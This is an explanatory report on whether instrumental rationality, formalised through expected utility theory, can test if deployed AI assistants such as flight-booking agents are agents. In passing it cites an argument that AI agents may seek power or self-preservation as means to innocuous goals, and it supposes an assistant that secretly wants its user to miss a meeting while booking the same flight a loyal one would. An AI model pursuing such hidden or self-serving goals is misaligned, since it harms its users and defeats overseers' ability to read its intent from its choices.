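# Instrumental rationality as a test of whether AI systems are agents

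## Agents, goals and instrumental rationality

Instrumental rationality is taking suitable means to one's goals, given one's beliefs. Philosophers treat it as part of practical rationality, and some treat it as the whole. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, formalizes it. Instrumental rationality also suggests a test for agency. An agent, in the basic sense, is a system that acts to bring about goals in light of how it represents the world, so a system that regularly picks means that suit its goals and its representation of the world seems a good candidate. What counts as an agent has become a practical question because companies now sell AI products as "agents" and other people have to decide how to treat them.

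### A travel assistant

On 12 November 2026 four companies announced that an AI travel assistant had bought an airline ticket from start to finish. According to FinWave Japan's *Travelportなど4社、AIエージェントが航空券の検索・予約・決済・発券を完了* (2026), Booked AI's assistant fetched live offers from a major airline through the distribution company Travelport. The user reviewed the flight and fare in a chat window and approved that booking at that price. Mastercard's system then paid with a token that stood in for the card number. The assistant never had access to the number, which stayed in a vault at a fourth firm, Basis Theory. A mismatch between the transaction and the user's approval would have stopped the payment.

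That was a demonstration with no launch date, but similar products are arriving. *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent* (Dent, 2026) describes one that can book trips, concert tickets and restaurants. However, United has banned AI agents from booking flights for customers, according to *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents* (Stoltz, 2026).

All these stories use the word "agent", but the word alone doesn't show that a system is one. A fare-comparison website also searches and ranks flights, and most people would call it just a tool. Suppose a user asks to be in Lisbon by noon on Friday for under 300 euros. A script with fixed steps opens the airline's page, finds the direct flight full and stops. A good assistant looks for a connection through Madrid, notices that it lands at one o'clock, and tries Thursday evening instead, all without being given those steps. *Agency in Humans and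 AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) gives a similar case, in which an assistant that has to buy a cinema ticket checks showings, reviews and the user's known tastes without being prompted to. In both cases the assistant keeps the same goal while changing the means. People are tempted to call a system an agent when it behaves this way, and describing the pattern requires a few definitions.

### Goals, means and coherence

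A final goal is something a system pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps to achieve another goal. If the assistant's final goal is to carry out the Lisbon request, then finding a seat and entering passport details are instrumental goals. A final goal need not be permanent, and the system need not have come up with it. Chai and Railton observe that present AI agents can choose sub-goals and plans but mostly get their end goals from humans, whereas agents in nature also form and modify their end goals. Instrumental goals worry people in AI safety because a system can adopt them without anyone specifying them. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that even an innocuous final goal can lead an AI agent to seek power or its own preservation as a means to that goal.

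In this literature, means are things an agent does, not the tools it uses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) counts anything that may help bring about the end as a means, whether it causes the end, forms part of it, meets a precondition or prevents an obstacle. A means need not be certain to work; joining a waiting list can be one. Way's *Instrumental Rationality* gives a simple example: if you decide to give up smoking, it is rational to stop buying cigarettes and irrational to take no means to that end at all.

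Instrumental rationality requires at least means-end coherence. A person violates this requirement when she intends an end, believes she will achieve it only if she now intends a certain means, and still does not intend that means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* gives three ways to resolve the conflict, which are to intend the means, drop the end, or give up the belief. Suppose an assistant intends to arrange a Friday arrival and believes this requires booking the last seat on the seven o'clock flight. It can intend to book the seat, abandon the deadline, or give up the belief on discovering that a train would also arrive in time. It cannot coherently keep both the goal and the belief without intending to book the seat.

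Coherence in this strict sense requires only that an agent take the means that are indispensable to its end. Someone who intends to go to Alaska, and knows that flying would get them there, is not incoherent for refusing to fly, since they may intend to go by sea. In most of a travel assistant's work, too, many routes would do, and the skill lies in comparing them. So "suitable" has to cover better and worse means as well as indispensable ones, and comparing them requires decision theory.

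Instrumental rationality is relative to what the agent believes. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a woman who wants a gin and tonic mixes tonic with petrol because she thinks the petrol is gin. Her belief is false, but she has made no mistake about means and ends. Similarly, an assistant that books from an out-of-date timetable may be a poor product and still be instrumentally rational. The standard is also relative to the agent's goals, however bad they are. A madman who wants a nuclear war and presses the button that will start one is acting coherently.

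### The instrumental test

Under this criterion, a system is an agent if its behaviour is instrumentally rational to a sufficient degree. The criterion does not require perfect rationality because nobody is instrumentally rational all the time. For example, people who have decided to give up smoking sometimes still buy cigarettes.

The test is appealing largely because it can be applied without first establishing that a system feels anything. It also applies in the same way to a commuter choosing a train, a bird hiding food for the winter, a firm setting its prices or a program booking a flight. Researchers in separate fields have arrived at similar ideas. In physics, *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) treats an agent as something that models the world, compares the consequences of its possible actions and selects the one that best advances its goals. *Agency as a New Organizing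 Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) borrows Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, in which a decision is judged in light of the information, time and computing power available to whoever made it. On this view, an AI agent behaves correctly if it decides reasonably given what it knows and can do.

An obvious objection is that the test is too easy to pass. A motion-sensitive light switch responds to its surroundings, and one could say that it "wants" the room lit when someone is in it. Chai and Railton place such switches at the very bottom of the scale, with little agency. They attribute more agency to a sponge larva, which swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place to anchor, and to a robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room. The test can accommodate this ranking. A switch with one response to one stimulus has almost no picture of the world and no means to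 choose between, so the idea of instrumental rationality hardly applies to it.

### The textbook definition and the philosophers' definitions

Computer science has long used a looser definition, which does not require an agent to have goals. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their standard textbook on AI, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig count as an agent anything that one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. They admit that even a pocket calculator qualifies, since one could view it as choosing to display "4" after someone types 2 + 2. They add that this view would hardly help anyone understand calculators, and that they intend the notion as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents.

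Their *rational* agent has something like a goal. It selects the action that it can expect to do best on a performance measure, given what it has perceived so far and its built-in knowledge. The designer typically supplies the measure. Their example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, which sucks up dirt when it finds any and otherwise moves to the other square. If the measure awards one point per clean square at each time step, the machine is rational. If it also deducts a point for every movement, the same machine does badly, because it behaves exactly as before and keeps moving between two clean squares. The instrumental test has the same weakness, since no one can judge whether a system's means are suitable without first specifying its goals.

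Engineers who build on language models now tend to require more of an agent than sensors and actuators. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent as a loop of perceiving, reasoning, acting and observing the consequences, which runs until the system reaches a goal or runs out of budget. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) proposes a stricter definition that would exclude basic chatbots, systems without memory and anything that does not plan over several steps.

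The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes a standard conception on which an agent is a being that can act intentionally, and acting intentionally is closely tied to acting for a reason. The standard theory adds a causal condition: the right mental states, such as beliefs, desires and intentions, must cause the action in the right way. Behaviour alone cannot show that this condition holds. At a symposium in May 2026, the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi argued that language models have no beliefs or desires and only reproduce patterns in text (Facal 2026, *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*). *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) treats this question as largely empirical, to be settled by finding out whether a system has internal states that play the role of beliefs. That seems the better starting point, since Hattiangadi's description of how these models work does not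 by itself rule out such states.

*AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) sets a much stricter standard for agency, requiring an intention of one's own, a representation of the situation, the possibility of a different outcome, a moment of conscious decision and, ultimately, responsibility. It argues that AI systems fail chiefly because people set their purposes. But this argument would also rule out a human travel agent, whose customer chooses the destination. A better argument is that the travel agent pursues the customer's goal for the sake of further goals, such as earning a wage, while the software may have no further goals.

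### Levels and profiles

Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, told the same symposium that these debates go wrong by treating agency as a single, all-or-nothing thing. In Facal's summary, he distinguishes three levels. Minimal agency involves goal-directed behaviour, interaction with an environment and some adaptive autonomy. Intentional agency adds beliefs, desires and intentions, so that the agent represents the world and pursues the outcomes it prefers. Rational agency, which Sebo associates most closely with adult humans, adds self-reflection and the ability to revise beliefs and desires in light of reasons.

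Only rational agency includes revising what one wants. The instrumental test concerns goals and beliefs, so it roughly corresponds to the intentional level, and the shared word "rational" is misleading. An assistant that was very good at getting people to Lisbon but could not ask whether the trip was worth making would be instrumentally rational without being a rational agent in Sebo's sense.

Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, gives up the ladder as well. He describes each system by an agency profile, its position on five dimensions:

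| Dimension | What raises a system's position | Simple examples |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Having preferences and acting on them; working out the expected value of actions from their outcomes | All living beings; a chess engine |
| Autonomy | Starting its own activity; learning about the world | All animals; game-playing software that learns from rewards |
| Efficacy | Affecting the world without someone else's help | All animals; goal-directed robots |
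| Planning | Learning that an outcome can be worth having for what it leads to; planning far ahead | Scrub jays; software that learns from rewards |
| Intentionality | Acting for reasons and reflecting on them | Humans; perhaps intelligent animals |

A system must have some goal-directedness to be an agent. The other four dimensions can vary independently, so it often makes no sense to ask which of two systems has "more" agency. One system clearly has more only when it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one.

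The instrumental test covers the goal-directedness and planning parts of this profile fairly well but barely measures efficacy. Dung mentions people with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes. They score very low on efficacy but would easily pass the test through the choices they communicate. The test is more convenient for a yes-or-no answer. The profile would be more useful to someone deciding how closely to supervise a booking assistant, because a system that only recommends flights and one that pays for them may choose equally suitable means despite differing in efficacy.

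### Consciousness, moral status and responsibility

Whether a system is an agent is a separate question from whether it is conscious. Dung deliberately leaves consciousness out of his five dimensions because it is notoriously hard to investigate, and a definition of agency that relied on it would be just as hard to apply. He leaves open whether a being could score the maximum on all five without having any experiences. Chai and Railton see little reason at present to think that AI agents have experiences, but they still describe these systems as agents.

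Moral status, meaning whether a being's interests count for their own sake, is a separate question. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Sebo linked rights to welfare interests and duties to rational and moral agency. A newborn baby has rights but no duties. An AI system might have either, both or neither, and passing the instrumental test would not show which.

Responsibility causes the most trouble in practice. *AI Narrative Breakdown* warns that calling AI systems independent agents diverts attention from the companies and authorities that build, buy and deploy them. The warning is sound, but it doesn't rule out the word "agent", because calling a system an agent doesn't imply that those companies and authorities aren't responsible. An employer may have to answer for what an employee does, even though the employee is an agent. In the ticket demonstration, the airline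 remained the merchant throughout and the cardholder had to approve each purchase, and those arrangements work the same way whether or not the assistant is an agent.

### The deployed system and the model

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. A deployed system booked the flight, using the model together with its instructions, memory, tools and surrounding software. The test has to judge this whole system. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), the engineering reason is that an agent works in a closed loop with its environment, in which it observes, updates its state, decides, acts and takes the result into account, while a single call to a model contains no such loop.

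Dung holds that language models without additions lack autonomy and efficacy. Connecting the same model to a booking service and a means of payment increases its efficacy without changing the model itself. A system working towards a Friday noon deadline may lose track of it if its memory is removed. Two products built on the same model can therefore differ in whether they count as agents, and often we can't say whether a model is an agent without a description of the product.

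It can be hard to say where the assistant ends and its environment begins. Mastercard's check that the user has approved a purchase could count as part of the assistant, making it a cautious buyer, or as part of the environment. The second reading seems more natural, since a shopper whose bank declines a card has not exercised restraint. Because this choice affects the test's result, anyone applying the test should state it before looking at the assistant's behaviour.

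### The order of the questions

Testing whether a particular system is an agent starts with specifying its options, beliefs and goals precisely enough that its behaviour could fail to fit them. The next step is to examine evidence from AI systems in use. If a system passes, a sceptic can still reply that it chooses nothing, and that talk of choosing is only a convenient way to predict its behaviour. The dispute is sharper when options are hard to rank, as when a cheap flight with a night in an airport competes with an expensive direct one and neither seems better. Choosing may not require a ranking, whereas optimisation does, because it means finding the option that scores highest on a given measure.

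After discussing choice, the report covers whether an agent that is only instrumentally rational could ever have grounds to change a final goal, how an agent might do so for reasons, and how an observer could tell such a change from an accident or a developer's update. These questions come later because nobody can tell whether the travel assistant has revised its goal without knowing what the goal was.

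## Stating the test: options, beliefs and utilities

Two people watching the same assistant at work could disagree about whether it picked suitable means. Expected utility theory settles such disagreements by giving each option a score based on what the agent believes and wants. A rational agent takes an option with the highest score. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls this the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, though some challenge it.

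### Expected utility

An option is a course of action open to an agent at a given moment. Its result depends partly on facts outside the agent's control, such as the weather or a strike. Decision theorists call these facts states of the world. An outcome is the result, described in enough detail to cover everything the agent cares about. Suppose the travel assistant's user has a meeting in Lisbon at noon on Friday, and the assistant can book either a flight or a train. The possible outcomes are that the user arrives on time, arrives late or misses the meeting.

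The expected utility of an option is the average value of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o)

Here A is the option and o is one of its possible outcomes. The utility U(o) is a number that represents how much the agent wants o. P(o given A) is the probability, between 0 and 1, that o occurs if the agent takes A. Σ means that we calculate the product for every possible outcome and add the results.

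| Outcome | Utility | Probability by flight | Probability by train |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Late | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Misses the meeting | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |

The flight scores (0.80 × 1) + (0.05 × 0.4) + (0.15 × 0) = 0.82. The train scores (0.60 × 1) + (0.40 × 0.4) + (0 × 0) = 0.76. The train never makes the user miss the meeting, but it is late so often that the flight scores higher. An assistant with these beliefs and goals that booked the train would be making a small mistake.

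The result depends on how far apart the utilities are as well as on their order. If arriving late were worth 0.6, the outcomes would keep the same order, but the train would have the higher expected utility, at 0.84 to the flight's 0.83. The result also depends on beliefs. If news of a strike raised the flight's chance of missing the meeting from 0.15 to 0.25, and cut its chance of being on time to 0.70, the flight's expected utility would fall to 0.72 and the assistant should switch to the train.

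Decision theorists disagree about how to interpret "given A", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the dispute with Newcomb's problem. A predictor lets someone take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box that holds $1,000. She has put $1 million in the closed box if she predicted that the person would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted otherwise. Her predictions are 90 per cent accurate. Evidential decision theory treats the choice as evidence of what she predicted, so taking only the closed box is worth $900,000 on average and taking both is worth $101,000. Causal decision theory counts only what the choice can bring about. The closed box's contents are already fixed, so taking both always yields $1,000 more. The same choice would therefore pass the instrumental test under one theory and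 fail it under the other. The dispute hardly matters for a booking assistant, because booking a flight is no evidence about the weather, and the two theories agree in such cases.

### The axioms and the theorem

Decision theorists now usually treat utility as a measure of preference, so the 0.4 for arriving late is not a sum of money or an amount of pleasure. They measure utility with gambles, a method the philosopher Frank Ramsey suggested in 1926 and the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern suggested again in 1944. The best outcome is given a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. The utility of arriving late then depends on which gamble between those two the agent likes exactly as much as arriving late for certain. If it is a gamble with a 40 per cent chance of arriving on time and a 60 per cent chance of missing the meeting, arriving late has a utility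 of 0.4.

This procedure assumes that the agent ranks gambles by their expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern replaced that assumption with four conditions on preferences, called axioms. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), A ≼ B means the agent finds B at least as good as A, and A ∼ B means it finds them equally good. The gamble {pA, (1−p)B} yields A with probability p and B otherwise.

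| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | A ≼ B or B ≼ A | The agent can compare any two options. |
| Transitivity | If A ≼ B and B ≼ C, then A ≼ C | If B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. |
| Continuity | If A ≼ B ≼ C, then {pA, (1−p)C} ∼ B for some p from 0 to 1 | Some gamble between the worse and the better option is exactly as good as the one in the middle. |
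| Independence | A ≼ B exactly when {pA, (1−p)C} ≼ {pB, (1−p)C}, for any C and any p above 0 | Mixing the same third thing into both options, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking alone. |

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over gambles satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function represents them, meaning that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Mathematicians call such a result a representation theorem. The function is unique except for its zero point and its unit. If we multiply every utility in the travel example by ten and add five, the outcomes are worth 15, 9 and 5, and the flight still beats the train, by 13.2 to 12.6. Because the zero point and unit are arbitrary, we can't compare one agent's utility of 0.4 with another's.

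An agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms behaves as though it were maximising expected utility, even if it calculates nothing. Whether anything inside it corresponds to the probabilities and utilities is a separate question.

All of the axioms are open to dispute. Many philosophers doubt that a rational agent must be able to rank every pair of options, as completeness requires. Continuity seems to fail when people say they would accept no risk of death, however small, for $10. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 note, which carries such a risk.

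The French economist Maurice Allais introduced a more stubborn counterexample to independence in the early 1950s. In one version, people choose between $2,400 for certain and a gamble with a 33 per cent chance of $2,500, a 66 per cent chance of $2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many take the certain sum. They then choose between a 34 per cent chance of $2,400 and a 33 per cent chance of $2,500, and many go for the larger prize. The second pair is the first with a 66 per cent chance of $2,400 removed from both options, so independence requires the ranking to stay the same. No utility function for money can produce both choices. If the instrumental test required people to follow the axioms strictly, many sensible people would fail it.

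### Deriving beliefs as well as utilities

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's gambles have given probabilities, like bets on a roulette wheel, but a travel assistant isn't given the probability of a strike. Ramsey sketched a way to derive both an agent's probabilities and its utilities from its preferences, and Leonard Savage proved a fuller result of this kind in 1954.

The method relies on bets. Suppose an agent can choose between two bets with the same prize, one that it wins if the flight is on time and one that it wins if the train is on time. If it prefers the bet on the flight, it considers the flight more likely to be on time. The prize is the same, so only a difference in belief can explain the preference. In Savage's theory, an act is any assignment of outcomes to states of the world. Savage showed that if an agent's preferences among acts satisfy his six axioms, those preferences determine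 a single probability function for its beliefs and a utility function that is unique in the same sense as before.

This matters for the test because we can't separate an assistant's beliefs from its goals by observing a single choice. An assistant that books the train may believe the flight is unreliable, or it may place little weight on the user arriving on time. Either can make the train the better option in the calculation above.

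Savage's result, however, requires preferences over acts that nobody could perform, including, for every outcome, an act that produces it in every state. The assistant would need to rank an act that gets the user to Lisbon on time even if every airport and railway has closed. Richard Jeffrey's rival theory doesn't need such acts, but it allows the same preferences to fit two probability functions that differ on which of two events is more likely. An observer would probably do better to find out separately what information the assistant had than to try to recover all its beliefs from its bookings.

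### Money pumps

One defence of transitivity appeals only to the agent's own preferences. Suppose the assistant prefers the train to the flight, the coach to the train, and the flight to the coach, and will pay €5 for each improvement. It starts with a flight ticket and pays €5 to swap it for a train ticket, €5 more to swap that for a coach ticket, and another €5 to swap back to the flight. It now has the ticket it started with and €15 less. Someone could repeat these trades to take more of its money, which is why philosophers call such an agent a money pump.

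The agent chose every step and ended up worse off by its own standards, since it would rather have kept the flight and the €15. The cycle is therefore a failure of instrumental rationality, however unusual the agent's goals are. No utility function can describe the cycle, because the flight would need a higher number than the coach, the coach a higher number than the train, and the train a higher number than the flight. The argument assumes that an agent will trade whenever it prefers what is on offer, but an agent that foresaw the whole sequence might refuse the first swap.

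Some philosophers, among them Larry Temkin, think cyclic preferences can be reasonable. Someone comparing cars may attend to speed in one comparison, safety in another and beauty in a third. John Broome replies that if the comparison changes how good an option is, the option's description should include the comparison. "The flight when the alternative was a coach" is then a different option from "the flight when the alternative was a train", and the cycle disappears. Redescribing the outcomes in the same way makes the choices of Allais's gamblers consistent, because for them winning nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 is worse than simply winning nothing.

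Such redescriptions are sometimes fair, because people do try to avoid regret. But if we can redescribe options without limit, no behaviour can violate the axioms.

### The rock that maximises utility

The main formal objection to the instrumental test takes this to its extreme. We can define a utility function for any object that gives 1 to whatever its behaviour brings about and 0 to anything else, and the object then gets the highest possible score. In *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, Ronny Fernandez accepts that every object in the universe perfectly maximises a function of this kind. A rock does, and so does the booking script that finds the direct flight full and stops, if stopping there has a utility of 1. Both score higher than a good travel assistant that sometimes makes mistakes in getting people to Lisbon.

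Fernandez was replying to Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, who had argued that we can't infer that a system pursues goals merely because we can model it as an expected utility maximiser. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* illustrates Shah's argument with a creature that just twitches. A flat utility function also illustrates it, because if every outcome is equally good, every action is a best action. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) observe in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* that anything counts as an agent on those terms. They add that such a model makes no false predictions, but only because it makes no predictions with any content.

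The objection doesn't contradict the representation theorem, which is about preferences over a huge range of gambles, most of which an agent never faces. An observer sees only what the system did, once, in circumstances that never recur exactly, and can always find some utility function that fits. One response is to accept this and treat expected utility theory as a way of describing beliefs and desires, with no standard that anyone could fail. That may suit an economist, but a test of agency needs such a standard, so we have to exclude some utility functions.

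#### Restricting the outcomes

The most direct fix is to limit what counts as an outcome. For a travel assistant, we might allow arrival times, costs and perhaps comfort, but not "stopped after the first web page" as an end in itself. The stalled script then fails the test, because it leaves the user at home when a connection through Madrid was available.

The drawback of restricting the goals is that somebody has to decide which ones are allowed, a question decision theory was meant to leave open. The restriction can easily exclude real goals, because people care about how they get results as well as the results themselves. A person who refuses to lie, whatever the benefits, values something about her own actions. Similarly, a user might tell the assistant never to buy from resellers. If we count only arrival times and prices, an assistant that obeyed this instruction and paid more would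 look irrational.

Jørgensen and colleagues add a condition that does not depend on the content of the goal. A "non-trivial" agent must follow different rules of behaviour in at least two settings. A motion-sensitive light switch fails this condition. If an electrician rewired the lamp so that the "on" signal turned it off, the switch would keep sending that signal when it detected motion, whereas a system trying to light the room would have to change its rule. The condition is useful but too weak on its own, because a system that changed its rules haphazardly would satisfy it and would still be maximising a flat utility function. We therefore need to restrict utility functions as well.

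#### Demanding simplicity

Fernandez proposes a different repair. He counts a system as goal-directed if the shortest accurate way to predict it treats it as pursuing a goal. He imagines sending someone a computer program that predicts a twitching robot. One program just prints "twitch" over and over. Another models the whole world, works out what would follow from each possible movement, and picks the movement that maximises a utility function for twitching. The longer program predicts no better, so the utility function adds nothing. Assuming a goal does help us predict a chess program. We could work through its code by hand, but it's far easier to ask what we would do in its position if we wanted to win.

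A program's length depends on the language it is written in. Fernandez replies that switching languages changes the comparison by at most a fixed amount, whatever the system. This limit helps with a complicated system, but with a thermostat the fixed amount could easily decide the result. If we instead ask which model is easiest for a given observer to use, the answer depends on the observer. Shah objected that many people's best model of their laptop is that it wants something. The laptop would then be an agent for its owner but not for the engineer who designed it.

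Another reader pointed out that to find the shortest description, we must first work out what the system does and compare that with what many possible maximisers would do. By then we may already know what we wanted the test to tell us.

#### Predicting new cases

We can fix a utility function in advance, rather than fitting one to past behaviour, and check whether it predicts choices in situations we have not yet observed. The function that rewards whatever the rock does cannot make such predictions, because nobody can write it out until the rock has done it. For the travel assistant, we would set the utilities at 1, 0.4 and 0, and predict that it will book the flight at the original probabilities and the train once it learns of the strike. A script that always books flights would still book the flight in the second case, contrary to the prediction.

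MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) quantify this idea in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. In their example, a mouse has cheese to its left or its right with equal probability, and runs towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. They hypothesise that the mouse is trying to get the cheese with some degree of competence. For each degree of competence, they model the mouse as behaving as randomly as possible while still achieving that level of success. They then choose the degree that best predicts the mouse's actual moves, and score the predictions by the average natural logarithm of the probability given to each move. The score is −0.50, against −0.69 for giving each direction a probability of one half. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness. A mouse that always ran to the cheese would have a goal-directedness of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two directions.

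A mouse that always ran right, wherever the cheese was, would score zero for the goal of reaching the cheese, because that goal would predict its choices no better than a coin toss. It would score 0.69 for the goal of running right, so the prediction method still needs a list of candidate goals. If the list includes every possible goal, the original problem returns. A mouse that always fled the cheese would also score 0.69, since its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. The maximum score rises with the number of decisions and options, so we can't directly compare the mouse's score with that of an assistant that makes fifty decisions.

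Prediction also requires that the assistant's goals and beliefs stay the same, or at least that we know about any changes. If the assistant learns that the railway has bought better trains, it may rationally book the train when we predicted the flight. If its goal changes between choices, each choice may suit the goal it had at the time, though neither goal fits the whole series. Prediction still seems the best basis for testing a product in use, because an observer can vary the fares and timetables and see what the assistant books. It works best with a short list of plausible goals, written down before the trial starts.

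### Limited time and computation

A trip with ten decisions and five alternatives for each has nearly ten million possible plans, and a travel assistant has perhaps a minute to pick one. Herbert Simon's notion of bounded rationality allows for such limits. He held that real agents "satisfice", meaning that they search only until they find an option that is good enough.

Satisficing can be a good policy by the standard of expected utility. Suppose the assistant could first run a check that showed with certainty whether the flight would make the user miss the meeting. There is a 15 per cent chance that it would, in which case the assistant would take the train, with an expected utility of 0.76. Otherwise it would keep to the flight. If the flight's problems don't affect the train, the expected utility of checking first is 0.82 + (0.15 × 0.76), or about 0.93. That is about 0.11 more than booking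 the flight without checking. But if the last seat might sell during the check, and that risk lowers expected utility by more than 0.11, booking at once is better.

According to *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, an AI agent faces such decisions continually, because it has to choose how much computation, money and human attention to spend on choosing. But deciding whether a check is worth making also takes time, and so does deciding whether to consider that question at all. The agent eventually has to stop without proof that it should, and a rule such as "take the first itinerary that arrives before noon and costs under 300 euros" may be the most sensible way to do so.

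The test therefore becomes a matter of degree, and it should count the size of an agent's mistakes as well as their number. Booking the train in the original example loses 0.06, while any plan certain to miss the meeting loses 0.82. A system that often made the smaller mistake could still pursue its goal better than one that sometimes made the larger. MacDermott and colleagues allow for mistakes in their measure by considering every level of competence, so a clumsy mouse can still count as pursuing the cheese.

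No point on such a scale marks where agency begins, so somebody has to choose a threshold. A company deciding whether an assistant may spend money unsupervised might reasonably set it higher than a biologist studying mice would. If an observer can blame every failure on limited computation, no system can fail the test. The observer therefore needs to state the system's limits in advance, as well as its goals: how long it has, what information it can reach and which tools it can use.

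The utilities come from outside the theory, and nothing in the theorem gives an agent a reason to want something else. As *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) notes, maximising expected utility is compatible with any ranking of final outcomes. An assistant might want its user to miss the meeting, so that missing it is worth 1, arriving late 0.4 and arriving on time 0. If the flight and the train are its only options, the flight scores 0.17 and the train 0.16. It books the same flight as the loyal assistant, and its choice is just as rational.

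## Applying the test to deployed AI systems

A single flight booking can't show whether an assistant is loyal or wants its user to miss a meeting. If a strike doubled the chance that the flight would make the user miss the meeting, a loyal assistant should switch to the train, while the other would have even more reason to choose the flight. Applying the instrumental test to a product in use mostly means finding changes like this, predicting how the system will respond to each one, and checking the predictions.

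### The procedure

The procedure has six steps. An observer should finish the first four before the trial starts, because one can always find a goal that fits behaviour one has already seen.

1. Fix the system's boundary. The travel assistant consists of a language model, its instructions, its memory and its booking tools. The bank's payment check stays outside.
2. List the options. An assistant that can't reach the railway's booking page reveals nothing about its goals by booking a flight.
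3. Propose a goal, and state what the system knows and how long it has. "Get the user to the meeting by noon" is specific enough to turn out wrong.
4. Predict what a system with that goal would do in each case.
5. Change one thing at a time. If the odds and the user's instructions change together, nobody can tell which of them the system responded to.
6. Compare the result with a simpler explanation, such as a fixed rule. If the rule predicts the behaviour just as well, the goal adds nothing.

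Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the observer should also run each case several times and vary the wording.

### Two changes to the travel example

Suppose a strike somewhat worse than the earlier one cuts the flight's chance of arriving on time to 0.65 and raises the chance of missing the meeting to 0.30. The chance of arriving late stays at 0.05. The flight now scores (0.65 × 1) + (0.05 × 0.4) + (0.30 × 0) = 0.67. The train still scores 0.76, so the assistant should switch to the train.

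The goal can also change while the odds stay at their original values. If the user says that lateness hardly matters, the utility of arriving late rises from 0.4 to 0.9. The train then scores (0.60 × 1) + (0.40 × 0.9) = 0.96 and the flight scores (0.80 × 1) + (0.05 × 0.9) = 0.845. The assistant should again book the train, although nothing about either journey has changed from the original case.

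A system that switches in both cases responds to beliefs and to goals. A fixed script that always books the flight fails the test. However, a script that books the train whenever a message mentions a strike or lateness would pass. To detect this script, the observer needs milder changes that mention a strike or lateness but leave the flight as the better choice, because the script would still book the train.

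| Case | Flight | Train | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original odds and goal | 0.82 | 0.76 | Flight |
| Serious strike | 0.67 | 0.76 | Train |
| Lateness hardly matters (0.9) | 0.845 | 0.96 | Train |
| Minor strike (on time 0.77, late 0.05, missed 0.18) | 0.79 | 0.76 | Flight |
| Lateness matters slightly less (0.5) | 0.825 | 0.80 | Flight |

The script that always books flights and the script that reacts to keywords each get three of the five cases right. A system that considers how likely each option is to achieve the goal gets all five.

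The cases also need to be hard to pass by luck. If every available flight landed before noon, booking one would be weak evidence that the system was aiming to arrive before noon. MacDermott and colleagues showed this in a small grid world by enlarging the goal area from one square to as many as four. A program that always moved optimally scored lower on goal-directedness as the area grew, because more ways of moving would have reached it.

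Psychologists use the same pair of changes on animals. According to *Hierarchical Action Control*, they define an action as goal-directed if it is sensitive to changes in both its consequences and their value. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes the standard experiments. In one, an animal learns to press a lever for food, and it presses less once the experimenter delivers the food whether or not it presses. In the other, an animal learns two actions that earn different rewards, then eats its fill of one reward. If its behaviour is goal-directed, it should lose interest in the action that earns that reward. An animal that keeps performing that action as before is acting out of habit, like the script that always books flights.

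In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn that experimenters who fail to reduce a reward's value enough will mistake goal-directed actions for habits. The same mistake is easy to make with software. An observer who made lateness only slightly less bad, and saw the assistant stick with the flight, might conclude that it was ignoring the user. The last row of the table shows that the assistant would be right to stick with the flight.

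### Consistent beliefs and preferences

The table supplies the assistant's probabilities and utilities. A deployed assistant has to form its own, and if these are inconsistent, it can't take suitable means to its goals. Researchers have therefore measured how consistent language models' judgments are.

*Latent Coherence* (2026) tests whether models' beliefs obey the law of total probability, under which an event's overall probability must equal the average of its probabilities in each possible circumstance, weighted by how likely each circumstance is. If there is a one-in-three chance of the serious strike, the flight's overall chance of being on time must be (1/3 × 0.65) + (2/3 × 0.80) = 0.75, which still makes it a better choice than the train. An assistant that accepted all those figures but put the overall chance at 0.70 would book the train by mistake. Coherence varied about 4.5-fold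 across seven frontier models, and longer reasoning did not predict which answers would be coherent.

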